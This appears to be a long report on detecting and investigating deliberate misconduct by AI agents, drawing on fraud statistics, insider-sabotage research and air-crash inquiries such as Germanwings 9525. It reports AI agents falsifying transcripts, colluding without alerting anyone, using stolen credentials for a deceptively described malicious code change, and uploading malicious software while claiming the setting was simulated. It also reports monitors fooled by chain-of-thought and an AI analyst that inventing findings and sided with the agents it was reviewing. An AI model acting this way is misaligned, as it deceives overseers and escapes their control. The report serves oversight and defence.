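| People involved | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Frauds typically lasted the same length of time however many people took part, even though members of a group can cover for each other. Groups took money faster, perhaps because they can get past controls that would stop a single thief. It could also be that large thefts need more people, or that groups more often include senior staff. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees.

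Recruiting an accomplice is also dangerous, because the colleague may refuse and report the attempt. Tips expose more frauds than any other method, and 55% of tips come from employees. Internal audit is next, exposing 15% of frauds, followed by management review with 13%. Dividing duties therefore adds a check and also increases the number of people who might notice wrongdoing and report it.

That benefit may be much smaller among AI agents. In the OpenAI incident, none of them alerted a person.

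### When the checker is a copy of the suspect

A developer can separate the duties of copies of the same model by restricting what each can access. For example, one copy can write code and another approve it, with ordinary permissions stopping either from doing both or from editing the log. Software can enforce these restrictions whatever the copies are inclined to do.

Judgement is harder to separate, because two copies of a model have the same training and weights, whereas two employees have different histories, loyalties and blind spots. If one copy overlooks a problem or decides that a forbidden act is justified, the other may well do the same, even if the two never communicate.

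The effect on ordinary errors is easy to calculate. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share *p* of the bad cases. If their misses are independent, both miss *p*² of them. If the misses have a correlation *r*, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term is the covariance of the two checkers' misses, which measures how much they tend to occur together. With *p* = 10%, two independent checkers both miss 1% of the bad cases, or 10 in 1,000. With *r* = 0.5, they both miss 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5%, or 55 in 1,000.

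| Correlation *r* | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10% |

Adding more copies may barely help. In the simplest model that fits the formula with *r* = 0.5, all copies give the same verdict on a random half of the cases and judge the other half independently. They all miss the same 10% of the first half, which is 5% of the total, and adding copies cannot reduce that.

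The formula describes errors whose correlation, *r*, is the same across all cases. A model that deliberately protected its copies could have a low *r* on ordinary mistakes and a very high *r* on the few cases that mattered.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as suspect and analyst

Wijk and colleagues faced this problem when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models behind the attack. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI.

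Wijk and colleagues list this reliance among the limitations of their report. The Sol agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not realise for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. Results also depended on how the question was put. The published figure for agents with a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts is at least 20%. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and also counted some other kinds of tampering, gave about 50%.

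More worryingly for an investigator, Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first write-up had, if anything, overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Société Générale's control staff had made much the same mistake when they accepted Kerviel's explanations.

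The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They could not rule out deception, because Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading transcripts full of collusion might have made it more inclined to collude. They had much stronger evidence of ordinary error than of deception.

Most of the transcripts came from a different OpenAI model, so Sol was usually not judging copies of itself. In the larger of the two sets that OpenAI supplied, 122 of the 1,196 transcripts were Sol's. People could re-read a sample from each model to see whether Sol was more lenient towards its own transcripts. This would not show whether Sol was also lenient towards the other model, which came from the same developer and may have had similar training.

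Wijk and colleagues thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. But people could not have read that much material in the time available. Investigators therefore need ways to use AI analysts without trusting them completely.

### Making AI checkers more independent

The most direct remedy is to use a different model, preferably from another developer. This should lower *r*, though probably not to zero, since developers train their models on much of the same text. The analyst would also be less likely to favour the suspect as one of its own copies. Confidentiality may be an obstacle. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought in the published report, to protect its intellectual property, so it might well refuse to send complete transcripts to a competitor. A model with publicly available weights could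 run on OpenAI's own machines instead, though it might be a less capable analyst.

Human spot checks are a second safeguard, and they should include transcripts that the AI analyst cleared. Checking only the transcripts it flagged can reveal false alarms but not misconduct it missed. A random sample of cleared transcripts reveals common errors well. If people re-read 300 randomly chosen cleared transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the analyst is wrong about fewer than 1% of those it clears. Rare misconduct is harder to catch with a random sample. If the analyst missed a serious act in 13 of 1,300 transcripts, a random sample of 100 would have about a one in three chance of including none of the 13.

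Spot checks can also be slow. Wijk and colleagues found the agents' messages and reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context, so even a short extract could take a long time to verify. For some episodes they had to rely on Sol's summary because they could not read the transcript closely enough to confirm what had happened.

Investigators can also plant cases whose answers they already know among the real ones, without telling the analyst which are which, and count the misses. This measures both *p* and *r*. Suppose two models each miss 20 out of 200 planted bad cases. If the models were independent, they would share about 2 misses. If they share 11, *r* is about 0.5, and the second model adds much less than an independent one would. Investigators also need to plant innocent cases, because a model that flags everything would get a perfect score on the bad ones.

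Wijk and colleagues did something close to this when they estimated when the agents acted. They tested their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls, which OpenAI retrieved. The falsified transcript entries that their search missed, including those of the agent that had started the message board, were an unplanned test of the same kind.

Planted cases have to resemble real ones. If they are too easy, the analyst will look better than it is, and if they are recognisable, it may take more care with them than with the rest. They should also include misconduct by copies of the analyst itself, since a model that is lenient only with its copies would otherwise pass. Even a good result covers only the kinds of misconduct that were planted.

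## Searching for behaviour that does not fit

Protected logs and divided duties produce better records, but somebody still has to notice what is wrong in them, often without a complaint or a suspect. Behavioural anomaly review means searching the records of many people or agents for unusual conduct, so that investigators know which few cases to examine closely.

### From a baseline to a shortlist

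A review has five steps:

1. Set a baseline by recording what is normal, both for each person and for others in the same job.
2. Choose indicators, such as files opened, failed logins or activity at odd hours.
3. Score how far each person departs from the baseline.
4. Send the highest scores to people who can find out what happened.
5. Use their findings to adjust the baseline, the indicators and the scoring.

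Suppose a clerk opens about 40 customer files a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of day-to-day variation) of 10. If the clerk opens 90 one day, the score is (90 − 40) / 10 = 5, far outside the usual range. The clerk may be stealing data or covering for a sick colleague. The fourth step needs people because both explanations produce the same score.

The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, a manual for employers, recommends setting baselines of normal behaviour for networks as well as staff, and combining information from several sources. Société Générale's separate teams failed to combine the alerts about Kerviel.

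In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) distinguishes anomaly detection from "policy detection". Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a person or computer as suspect. In policy detection, somebody decides in advance which behaviour is undesirable, and the software looks for it.

AI developers lean towards policy detection. OpenAI has a model read its internal coding agents' sessions after they end, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). The model checks tool calls and reasoning for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. Anthropic was less thorough with its evaluations. Until the summer of 2026, it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards,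 as it acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Such samples easily miss rare misconduct.

The fifth step can make a detector worse. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. If a detector learns from such decisions, each wrong dismissal trains it to ignore similar cases.

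### What the sabotage studies found

The best-known research on warning signs comes from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders set out to sabotage an organisation or harm someone in it. The researchers used investigators' reports, court records and interviews to trace each incident back from the damage to the moment when the insider first had the idea.

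Most of the insiders had technical jobs, and 59% had already left the organisation. A desire for revenge played some part in 84% of the incidents. Many had given signs beforehand:

| Before the attack, the insider | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Behaved in a way that concerned someone | 80% |
| Made plans to cause harm | 62% |
| Told others of a grievance, bad feeling or wish to cause harm | 58% |
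| Made open preparations, such as stealing backup copies | 47% |
| Took technical steps to set up the attack | 27% |
| Made a direct threat | 20% |

The "concerning" behaviour included lateness, absence, arguments with colleagues and poor work. Of the insiders who showed it, 74% faced consequences, but the attacks still took place. Organisations mostly discovered the sabotage because data looked wrong or a system had failed, and the people who noticed were usually not security staff.

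CERT researchers later studied 30 of the 49 cases in more detail. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, found that supervisors or colleagues had noticed concerning behaviour in 97% of these insiders. Beforehand, 87% had taken technical steps that the organisation failed to detect, such as downloading hacking tools, neglecting backups or setting up secret accounts. These shares are higher than in the first study, probably partly because the researchers chose cases with plenty of information, and a detailed file is more likely to mention an argument or a secret account.

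Moore and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". When managers trust an employee, they monitor that person less and so discover fewer warning signs. The lack of warning signs then seems to justify their trust, and they monitor even less. Moore and colleagues propose keeping a reasonable level of logging for everyone and looking more closely at anyone who has raised suspicion.

### Signs that innocent people share

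Both studies looked only at known offenders. Keeney and colleagues found their cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and warn that these may not represent other cases. Both studies leave out saboteurs who were never caught, and those saboteurs may have shown fewer signs.

The CERT studies also leave out innocent employees, which matters even more for a detector. Arguing with colleagues and arriving late would help identify saboteurs if 80% of them and 5% of other employees did so, but not if 80% of both groups did. The studies cannot show which is the case, and Moore and colleagues say that such case comparisons do not generalise with any confidence to a wider group.

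*Our Approach*, from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, separates "characteristics" from "indicators" for this reason. A characteristic is a pattern found among known offenders, such as heavy drinking. It becomes an indicator only when a comparison with the rest of the workforce shows that offenders differ. MITRE believes that most people working on insider threats mistake behaviours taken from single cases, and occasionally characteristics, for indicators.

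Personality traits have the same problem. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, reviewed the research for the US Defense Department and interviewed nine experts. They accept that traits such as a tendency to anger are related to the risk of an attack. But much of the evidence comes from case studies and assessments made after the event, and only a small minority of people with these traits ever attack. They advise against screening every applicant and would start screening with the highest-risk jobs.

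MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) supplies the missing comparison group. It describes a 2021 experiment in which 150 MITRE employees had to find sensitive information on the live company network, collect it and send it out. MITRE gave some of them a story in which this was ordinary work for a government customer. Others got a nearly identical story in which the recipient was a competitor, and some of this second group were experts in cyber attack and defence. Sensors recorded all participants' activity during the task, and for a week before and a week after.

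Researchers found combinations of actions that pointed to malicious intent, but anomaly detection did not help. This may be because sending out the files was equally unusual for both groups, so a detector of unusual behaviour would flag both. But the "malicious" employees were following instructions and had no real grievance or risk of prison, so real thieves might behave more oddly or take more care.

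### Why rare misconduct produces so many false alarms

Even a good indicator can mostly flag innocent cases. The reason is the base rate, which is how common the thing searched for is among all the cases searched. Bayes' rule combines it with the detector's accuracy to give the chance that a flagged run is really bad:

P(bad | flag) = P(flag | bad) × P(bad) / [P(flag | bad) × P(bad) + P(flag | good) × P(good)]

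Here P(bad | flag) means the probability that a run is bad, given that the detector flagged it. Suppose 1 run in 100,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Then:

P(bad | flag) = 0.9 × 0.00001 / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0009

If 100 of 10 million runs are bad, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,999,900 good runs will raise 99,999 false alarms. That is about 1,100 false alarms for each true one, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

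| Bad runs caught | Good runs wrongly flagged | True alarms in 10 million runs | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 99,999 | 1,111 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 99,999 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 111 |
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 1.1 |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching every bad run. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector of computer intrusions. His example was a small network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 of the innocent entries, a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve a false-alarm rate that low, and expected that staff who received mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all. The same arithmetic limits polygraph screening of employees.

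Checking in stages can reduce the flagged runs to a number that people can read. In the example, the first detector raises the share of bad runs from 1 in 100,000 among all runs to about 1 in 1,100 among flagged runs. A second check with the same accuracy would flag 81 bad runs and about 1,000 good ones, so roughly 1 in 13 would be bad. But the two checks together would miss 19 of the original 100 bad runs. The calculation also assumes that the checks make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both use the same model.

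The base rate depends on what counts as bad. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. The cases varied widely in severity, included failed attempts, and came partly from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Developers run so many tests that even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many cases.

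Minor misconduct seems to be common enough that most of an ordinary detector's flags would be correct. Anthropic searched the training of five models for cases where a model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it, and an automated classifier flagged about 2% to 4% of episodes. If the true rate were 2.5%, about 70% of the flags from the detector in the example would be correct. Reviewers would then have to find the few serious cases among thousands of genuine but trivial ones.

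### Anthropic's two searches

After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic looked for similar cases among its own models. In July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, from tests that also had internet access. This set contained a fourth incident, from January. An AI agent had helped with the July search, and Anthropic had been in a hurry to disclose what it found. The search seems to have missed the fourth incident because its transcript was never gathered, so a more accurate detector would not have caught it.

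Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts searched. If the second stage had wrongly flagged 1% of the transcripts it received, people would have had to read 92,000 of them. The first stage made the job manageable by discarding 98% of the material, but it checked for internet access rather than wrongdoing. If an agent had sabotaged the code it was writing or falsified a result without leaving a web address in the transcript, the first stage would have discarded that transcript. The search therefore provides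 good evidence about break-ins over the internet but little about other misconduct.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check. A search that missed half of all incidents like these would still find all four about one time in 16. All four also came from tests built by the same outside company, so a different kind of incident could be harder to find.

Using Claude to review Claude again raises the problem of a reviewer that resembles the system under investigation. Anthropic separately tested a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 on three of the incidents. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. The monitor treated this as true and flagged only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the tool calls and results, the monitor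 flagged about 50%.

Sometimes, though, the reasoning helps a monitor. In another incident, involving an internal research model, the monitor probably succeeded only because the model identified the harm in its written reasoning. An investigator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and examine anything that either version flagged, though this would produce more false alarms.

### What to compare a model with

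Investigators can compare a model's behaviour in ways that would be impossible with an employee, although they can't look for signs such as poor attendance, quarrels with colleagues or unusual working hours.

Investigators can put other models in the same situation. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from the point where the model committed itself to the upload, and let nine models choose the next step. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays. Most of the others did so in more than half, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always did. Mythos 5 looks unusual in this comparison, but the results depend on the situation. In replays of the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5 did so about 38% of the time. The replays also covered only one step and started from another model's actions, so they may not show how a model would behave from the beginning.

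Differences between versions can also be too small to stand out. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries and one without. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. It now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

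A second comparison, with other runs of the same task, can show whether an act was typical. During its incident, the internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When Anthropic replayed the same moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the outcome in the original transcript was unusually good.

Investigators can also compare how a model behaves when it seems to believe it is being watched with how it behaves when it seems to believe it is not. Anthropic ran a similar test by pausing the Mythos 5 transcript and asking the model whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told that the question was private and that operators would not read the reply. This suggests that its answers depended partly on who it thought would read them, though Anthropic does not consider the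 effect large, and the test measured the model's answers rather than its conduct.

Runs in which a model believes the situation is fake are a poor guide to how it behaves when it believes no one is watching, because a model that thinks it is in a test presumably expects someone to look at the results. In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those it treated either the whole setting or the people in it as fake. A wary model might also assume that it is always being watched, which would leave investigators with no unguarded conduct for comparison.

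### When every copy does the same thing

All these methods rely on differences between individuals, so they fail when everyone misbehaves in the same way. If every clerk in an office opens 90 files a day to steal data, the average is 90 and no clerk stands out. Employees rarely all turn dishonest together, but copies of a model may well act alike.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same test all mistook the same real company for their fictional target and attacked it. Comparing those runs with each other would have revealed nothing odd. In the OpenAI incident, the same kind of comparison would have singled out the few agents that held back from the attack.

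Earlier versions can share a fault too. Anthropic scored its models from 1 (best) to 10 on how far they twisted evidence to suit the task. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, which looked like an improvement because most of its predecessors averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. That score looks poor compared with those of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which average below 2, but those models came later. Mythos Preview, an earlier model that scored about 2.4, could have alerted Anthropic to the problem, but the company was not closely tracking this behaviour at the time.

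Investigators therefore also need standards that do not come from the model's own behaviour. Models from other developers may help, though they could have learned similar habits. Fixed rules are safer, because an act that breaks a rule is still a breach even if many copies of the model do it. But broad rules again produce false alarms. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous hacking flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the three transcripts the company tested, including many from before the model reached the internet. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in hacking tests, because they would flag the assigned work. It has instead built a narrower monitor that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment or use unexpected internet access, and alerts a person.

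## Deciding when an accident may have been a deliberate act

A search for unusual behaviour can uncover misconduct that nobody has noticed, but after a plane crash the harm is obvious, and investigators have to work out whether a machine failed, a person made a mistake or someone acted on purpose. Air accident investigators have faced this question several times, even though their job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. They have sometimes answered it convincingly, but in other cases official bodies have disagreed about the same evidence.

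### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015 an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The main account is the *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents. Investigators could read both of the aircraft's recorders, one for cockpit sound and one for flight data.

| Time (UTC) | What the recorders captured |
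|---|---|
| 09:30:24 | The cockpit door opens and closes as the captain leaves |
| 09:30:53 | The altitude selected on the autopilot changes within a second from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest possible setting, and the descent begins |
| 09:33:12 to 09:35:03 | The selected speed changes repeatedly, ending at the maximum of 350 knots |
| 09:34:31 | A buzzer sounds as someone asks to enter the cockpit |
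| 09:35:32 to 09:40:28 | Someone knocks on the door, then strikes it violently |
| 09:41:06 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The flight data showed no fault that could have contributed to the crash. To start this kind of descent, a pilot has to select a lower altitude and pull a knob. Controllers in Marseille called the aircraft 11 times and got no answer.

The speed changes are evidence that the co-pilot was conscious and had not collapsed, at least until 09:35. The breathing recorded in the cockpit is weaker evidence, because it shows that he was alive but an unconscious person also breathes. The microphones picked up one person's breathing until seven seconds before the impact. BEA attributed it to the co-pilot because it continued while the captain was talking and stopped while the co-pilot was eating.

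The locked door is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because it locks automatically whenever it closes. When someone outside enters the normal code, a buzzer sounds, and the door stays locked unless the pilot inside unlocks it. The pilot can also refuse entry, which disables the keypad for five minutes. An emergency code opens the door after 15 seconds unless the pilot intervenes.

To find out whether the co-pilot had used the lock switch, BEA investigators flew a similar A320 and recorded more than 50 cockpit sounds, but they could not identify the switch on the accident recording. That recording has one short buzz, most probably from a routine request, and no sign of the longer buzz that follows an emergency code. The missing buzz could mean that the co-pilot had disabled the keypad with the lock switch, or that the captain never entered the emergency code.

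The flight earlier that morning provided stronger evidence. On the way to Barcelona the captain had also left the cockpit for a few minutes. While the co-pilot was alone, the selected altitude dropped to 100 feet for three seconds. Later, over nearly two minutes, it was mostly at 100 feet, and it settled at 25,000 feet two seconds before the captain buzzed to be let back in. The aircraft was already descending on a controller's instructions, and the autopilot was in a mode in which these selections did not affect its path. French controllers' screens did not show the selected altitude, so they could not have noticed the changes.

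BEA's report states that the co-pilot's repeated selections of 100 feet "may be interpreted as a rehearsal for suicide". A separate BEA summary goes further and states that the co-pilot had practised the settings. The report's wording is better supported. The repeated selections are hard to explain as a slip, but their purpose is inferred from what happened two hours later.

BEA concluded that the co-pilot had deliberately crashed the aircraft to kill himself. It was less certain about his state of mind. A doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks earlier and recommended hospital treatment, but BEA's experts could not reach a definite diagnosis from the limited records. His relatives and private doctors refused interviews, as was their right.

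### Comparing the explanations

The reasoning behind a finding like this has four steps:

1. List the possible explanations, including faults, mistakes and illness as well as deliberate acts.
2. Work out what each would leave in the recordings and the wreckage.
3. Test those predictions with simulators, test flights and experiments on similar equipment.
4. Establish who or what moved the controls before asking why.

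Intelligence analysts use a similar method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the US Central Intelligence Agency. Heuer advised analysts to look mainly for evidence against each explanation, because the same facts often fit several. BEA did not present its evidence as a table, but the Germanwings case shows how one would work:

| Evidence | Fault | Mistake | Collapse | Deliberate act |
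|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected altitude drops to 100 feet | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Expected |
| Repeated speed changes | Unlikely | Possible | Very unlikely | Possible |
| No answer to radio calls | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected | Expected |
| Door stays locked | Possible | Unlikely | Expected | Expected |
| Same altitude selected on the previous flight | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected, if he rehearsed |

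Investigators can use the speed changes and the previous flight to tell a deliberate act from a collapse, but the silence and the locked door are consistent with both.

Bayes' rule, which gave the share of correct alarms earlier, can also express this as odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose investigators start out thinking that a fault is 50 times as likely as a deliberate act. They then find evidence that is ten times as likely under a deliberate act as under a fault, which lowers the odds to 5 to 1 in favour of a fault. A second, independent finding of the same strength makes a deliberate act twice as likely as a fault. Evidence that looks sinister but is equally likely under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

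Investigators can rarely put reliable numbers on these ratios, and findings are often less independent than they appear. The calculation also leaves out any explanation nobody has thought of. For example, investigators might have overlooked prompt injection as a possible explanation when Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results.

### EgyptAir 990

On 31 October 1999 a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt handed the investigation to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which attributed the crash to control inputs by the relief first officer, a spare co-pilot carried on long flights. The NTSB did not determine why he made them.

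According to an account published by EBSCO, the captain had gone to the bathroom and the relief first officer was presumably alone when he disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft then went into a steep dive. The captain returned during the dive, and somebody shut down the engines.

The Egyptian team blamed the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. Hydraulic devices called actuators move them. In a 200-page analysis, which Learmount reported in the aviation press, the team argued that the failure of two actuators was consistent with how the aircraft behaved.

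A deliberate act and broken actuators would both cause a sudden dive, but broken actuators would not disconnect the autopilot first or shut off the engines. Shutting off an engine does not prove an intention to crash, though, since it can be the first step in restarting one that has failed. The elevators normally move together, but after the captain returned they moved in opposite directions. Two pilots pulling and pushing against each other could cause this, and investigators had to check whether a fault could too.

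Investigators of the EgyptAir 767 crash used a 767 on the ground to measure how much force a pilot would need to split the elevators (set the left and right ones at different angles). They repeated the measurements with the control system altered to imitate various malfunctions. They also ran computer simulations, without a pilot, to calculate which control inputs would reproduce the recorded flight. The newspaper Dawn reported that the NTSB found no evidence that a mechanical failure had led to the crash. EgyptAir maintained that the facts did not support the theory of a deliberate dive.

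The technical group behind *Group Chairman's Aircraft Performance Study* (O'Callaghan, 2000) included engineers from EgyptAir, Egypt's civil aviation authority, Boeing and the US aviation regulator, so withheld data does not explain the disagreement. Yet Learmount found that the two sides' interpretations agreed only on the aircraft's path. Both countries had a stake in the outcome, because Egypt owned the airline and a US company had built the aircraft. Simulations could not fully settle the cause, because showing that certain inputs reproduce a dive does not rule out every other cause.

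The recorders also stopped before the flight ended, so nobody knows what the pilots were doing during the aircraft's last movements. Radar shows that it levelled out, climbed to about 25,000 feet and then went down again, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 767-366ER SU-GAP, Sunday 31 October 1999*.

The NTSB identified whose inputs caused the crash but left the reason open, so its finding is narrower than a finding of suicide. The board was right to separate the two questions, because the evidence about who made the inputs is considerably stronger than anything the recorders could show about why.

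### SilkAir 185

Investigators had even less evidence after the crash of SilkAir 185, a Boeing 737 that dived from 35,000 feet into a river in Sumatra on 19 December 1997, killing all 104 people on board. The data recorder had stopped shortly before the dive, and the voice recorder about six minutes before that.

A general loss of electrical power would not easily explain why the recorders stopped, because the crew answered a controller after the voice recorder had stopped. Somebody could have cut power to the recorders by pulling their circuit breakers, or separate faults could have stopped them. A recording that ends early looks much the same in either case, and the missing part might have settled the question.

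Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee led the investigation and concluded in 2000 that the technical evidence could not explain the crash. The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American-built, disagreed. It argued that someone had probably disconnected the voice recorder on purpose, that the flight path was consistent with sustained nose-down inputs by a pilot, and that the captain was more likely than the first officer to have made them. It also argued that the crew could have recovered from the dive but did not try.

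A mechanical fault was also a serious possibility. The NTSB itself had linked earlier 737 crashes to a valve that could jam and move the rudder the wrong way. In 2004 a Los Angeles jury blamed the valve for the SilkAir crash and ordered its manufacturer to pay damages to some of the families. The NTSB, the Indonesian committee and the jury reached different conclusions, partly because they were answering different questions under different rules. The Indonesian committee claimed the least, but its conclusion doesn't help anyone decide which danger to guard against.

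### When to notify the security authorities

If investigators suspect unlawful interference at any point in an investigation, Annex 13 requires them to alert the security authorities. Suspicion has to be enough because those authorities may need to preserve evidence or stop another attack long before anyone can prove what happened.

In the Germanwings case, investigators took about a day to suspect a deliberate act. Searchers found the voice recorder on the afternoon of the crash, and BEA received it the next day. After reading its data, investigators thought unlawful interference was probable. European law and an agreement BEA had signed with the French justice ministry six months earlier required them to pass the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities at once. The same rules let BEA continue its own investigation, which it did.

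The two inquiries then shared much of the physical evidence. The recorders reached BEA under judicial seal, and the judicial authorities ran the toxicology tests, which found antidepressants and a sleeping drug. But the purpose of a criminal inquiry is to determine whether someone should face charges, while BEA sought to explain why a pilot who was unfit to fly had been able to do so. It published 11 safety recommendations, on subjects including medical checks for pilots with a history of mental illness and the income pilots lose if they cannot fly.

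A safety inquiry into a deliberate act is useful because it can examine what gave someone the opportunity to commit it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors strong enough to keep attackers out, without fully considering a threat from inside. In 2015, such a door kept the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 out of the cockpit while the co-pilot deliberately crashed the aircraft. European regulators then recommended that two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times, which resembles separation of duties. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, thought this would make a suicide harder but not impossible, since some earlier cases had happened with both pilots present. It recommended no change to the door design because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater danger.

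Running two inquiries can limit investigators' access to evidence. BEA wanted to compare the Germanwings crash with similar events, but continuing court proceedings blocked access to some of the medical information it needed.

### Two unfinished inquiries

Air India 171, a Boeing 787, crashed shortly after takeoff from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. The engines' fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" and the engines lost power, according to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026). India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) had reported this in its preliminary findings of July 2025, which also described one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replying that he had not.

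That exchange fits all three kinds of explanation. If a fault was responsible, the denial was true. A pilot who moved the switches by mistake might not have known it, and one who moved them on purpose might have lied.

Investigators have since found nothing wrong with the mechanism that locks the switches in position, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026), but they were still examining the thrust control module in July 2026. Chitra's *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* reports that an Indian pilots' federation has run its own simulator tests and argues that they point to a system or electrical failure, though this is not an official finding.

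A July 2026 court filing revealed that the AAIB had carried out a "psychological autopsy", according to The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). This method reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from records and from people who knew them. The filing did not identify the person or give the result. It also said that media stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses unresponsive. Early suspicion can therefore damage the inquiry meant to test it, which is a reason to notify security authorities discreetly.

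On 18 November 2026 the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was almost finished, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). The captain's father has asked the court for an independent investigation. By then, the official findings had not established why the switches had moved, or that anyone had acted deliberately.

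Even less is known about China Eastern 5735, a Boeing 737 that crashed in southern China on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. The Chinese authorities' public updates reported no problem with the aircraft before take-off, the crew's qualifications or the weather, and gave no cause. *Cuatro primaveras a posteriori del mortal percance volátil de China Eastern* (Koya, 2026) reports that investigators had still offered no answers by the fourth anniversary. The lack of a reported fault does not show that the crash was deliberate, and the authorities' long silence is not evidence either way.

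### Triggers for an AI inquiry

An AI developer can adopt the same low threshold. If it protects the evidence only after proving misalignment, the agent may already have changed or deleted some of it. The developer should therefore decide beforehand which findings will turn an ordinary fault inquiry into one that also treats the agent as a suspect. The air crashes suggest four such findings.

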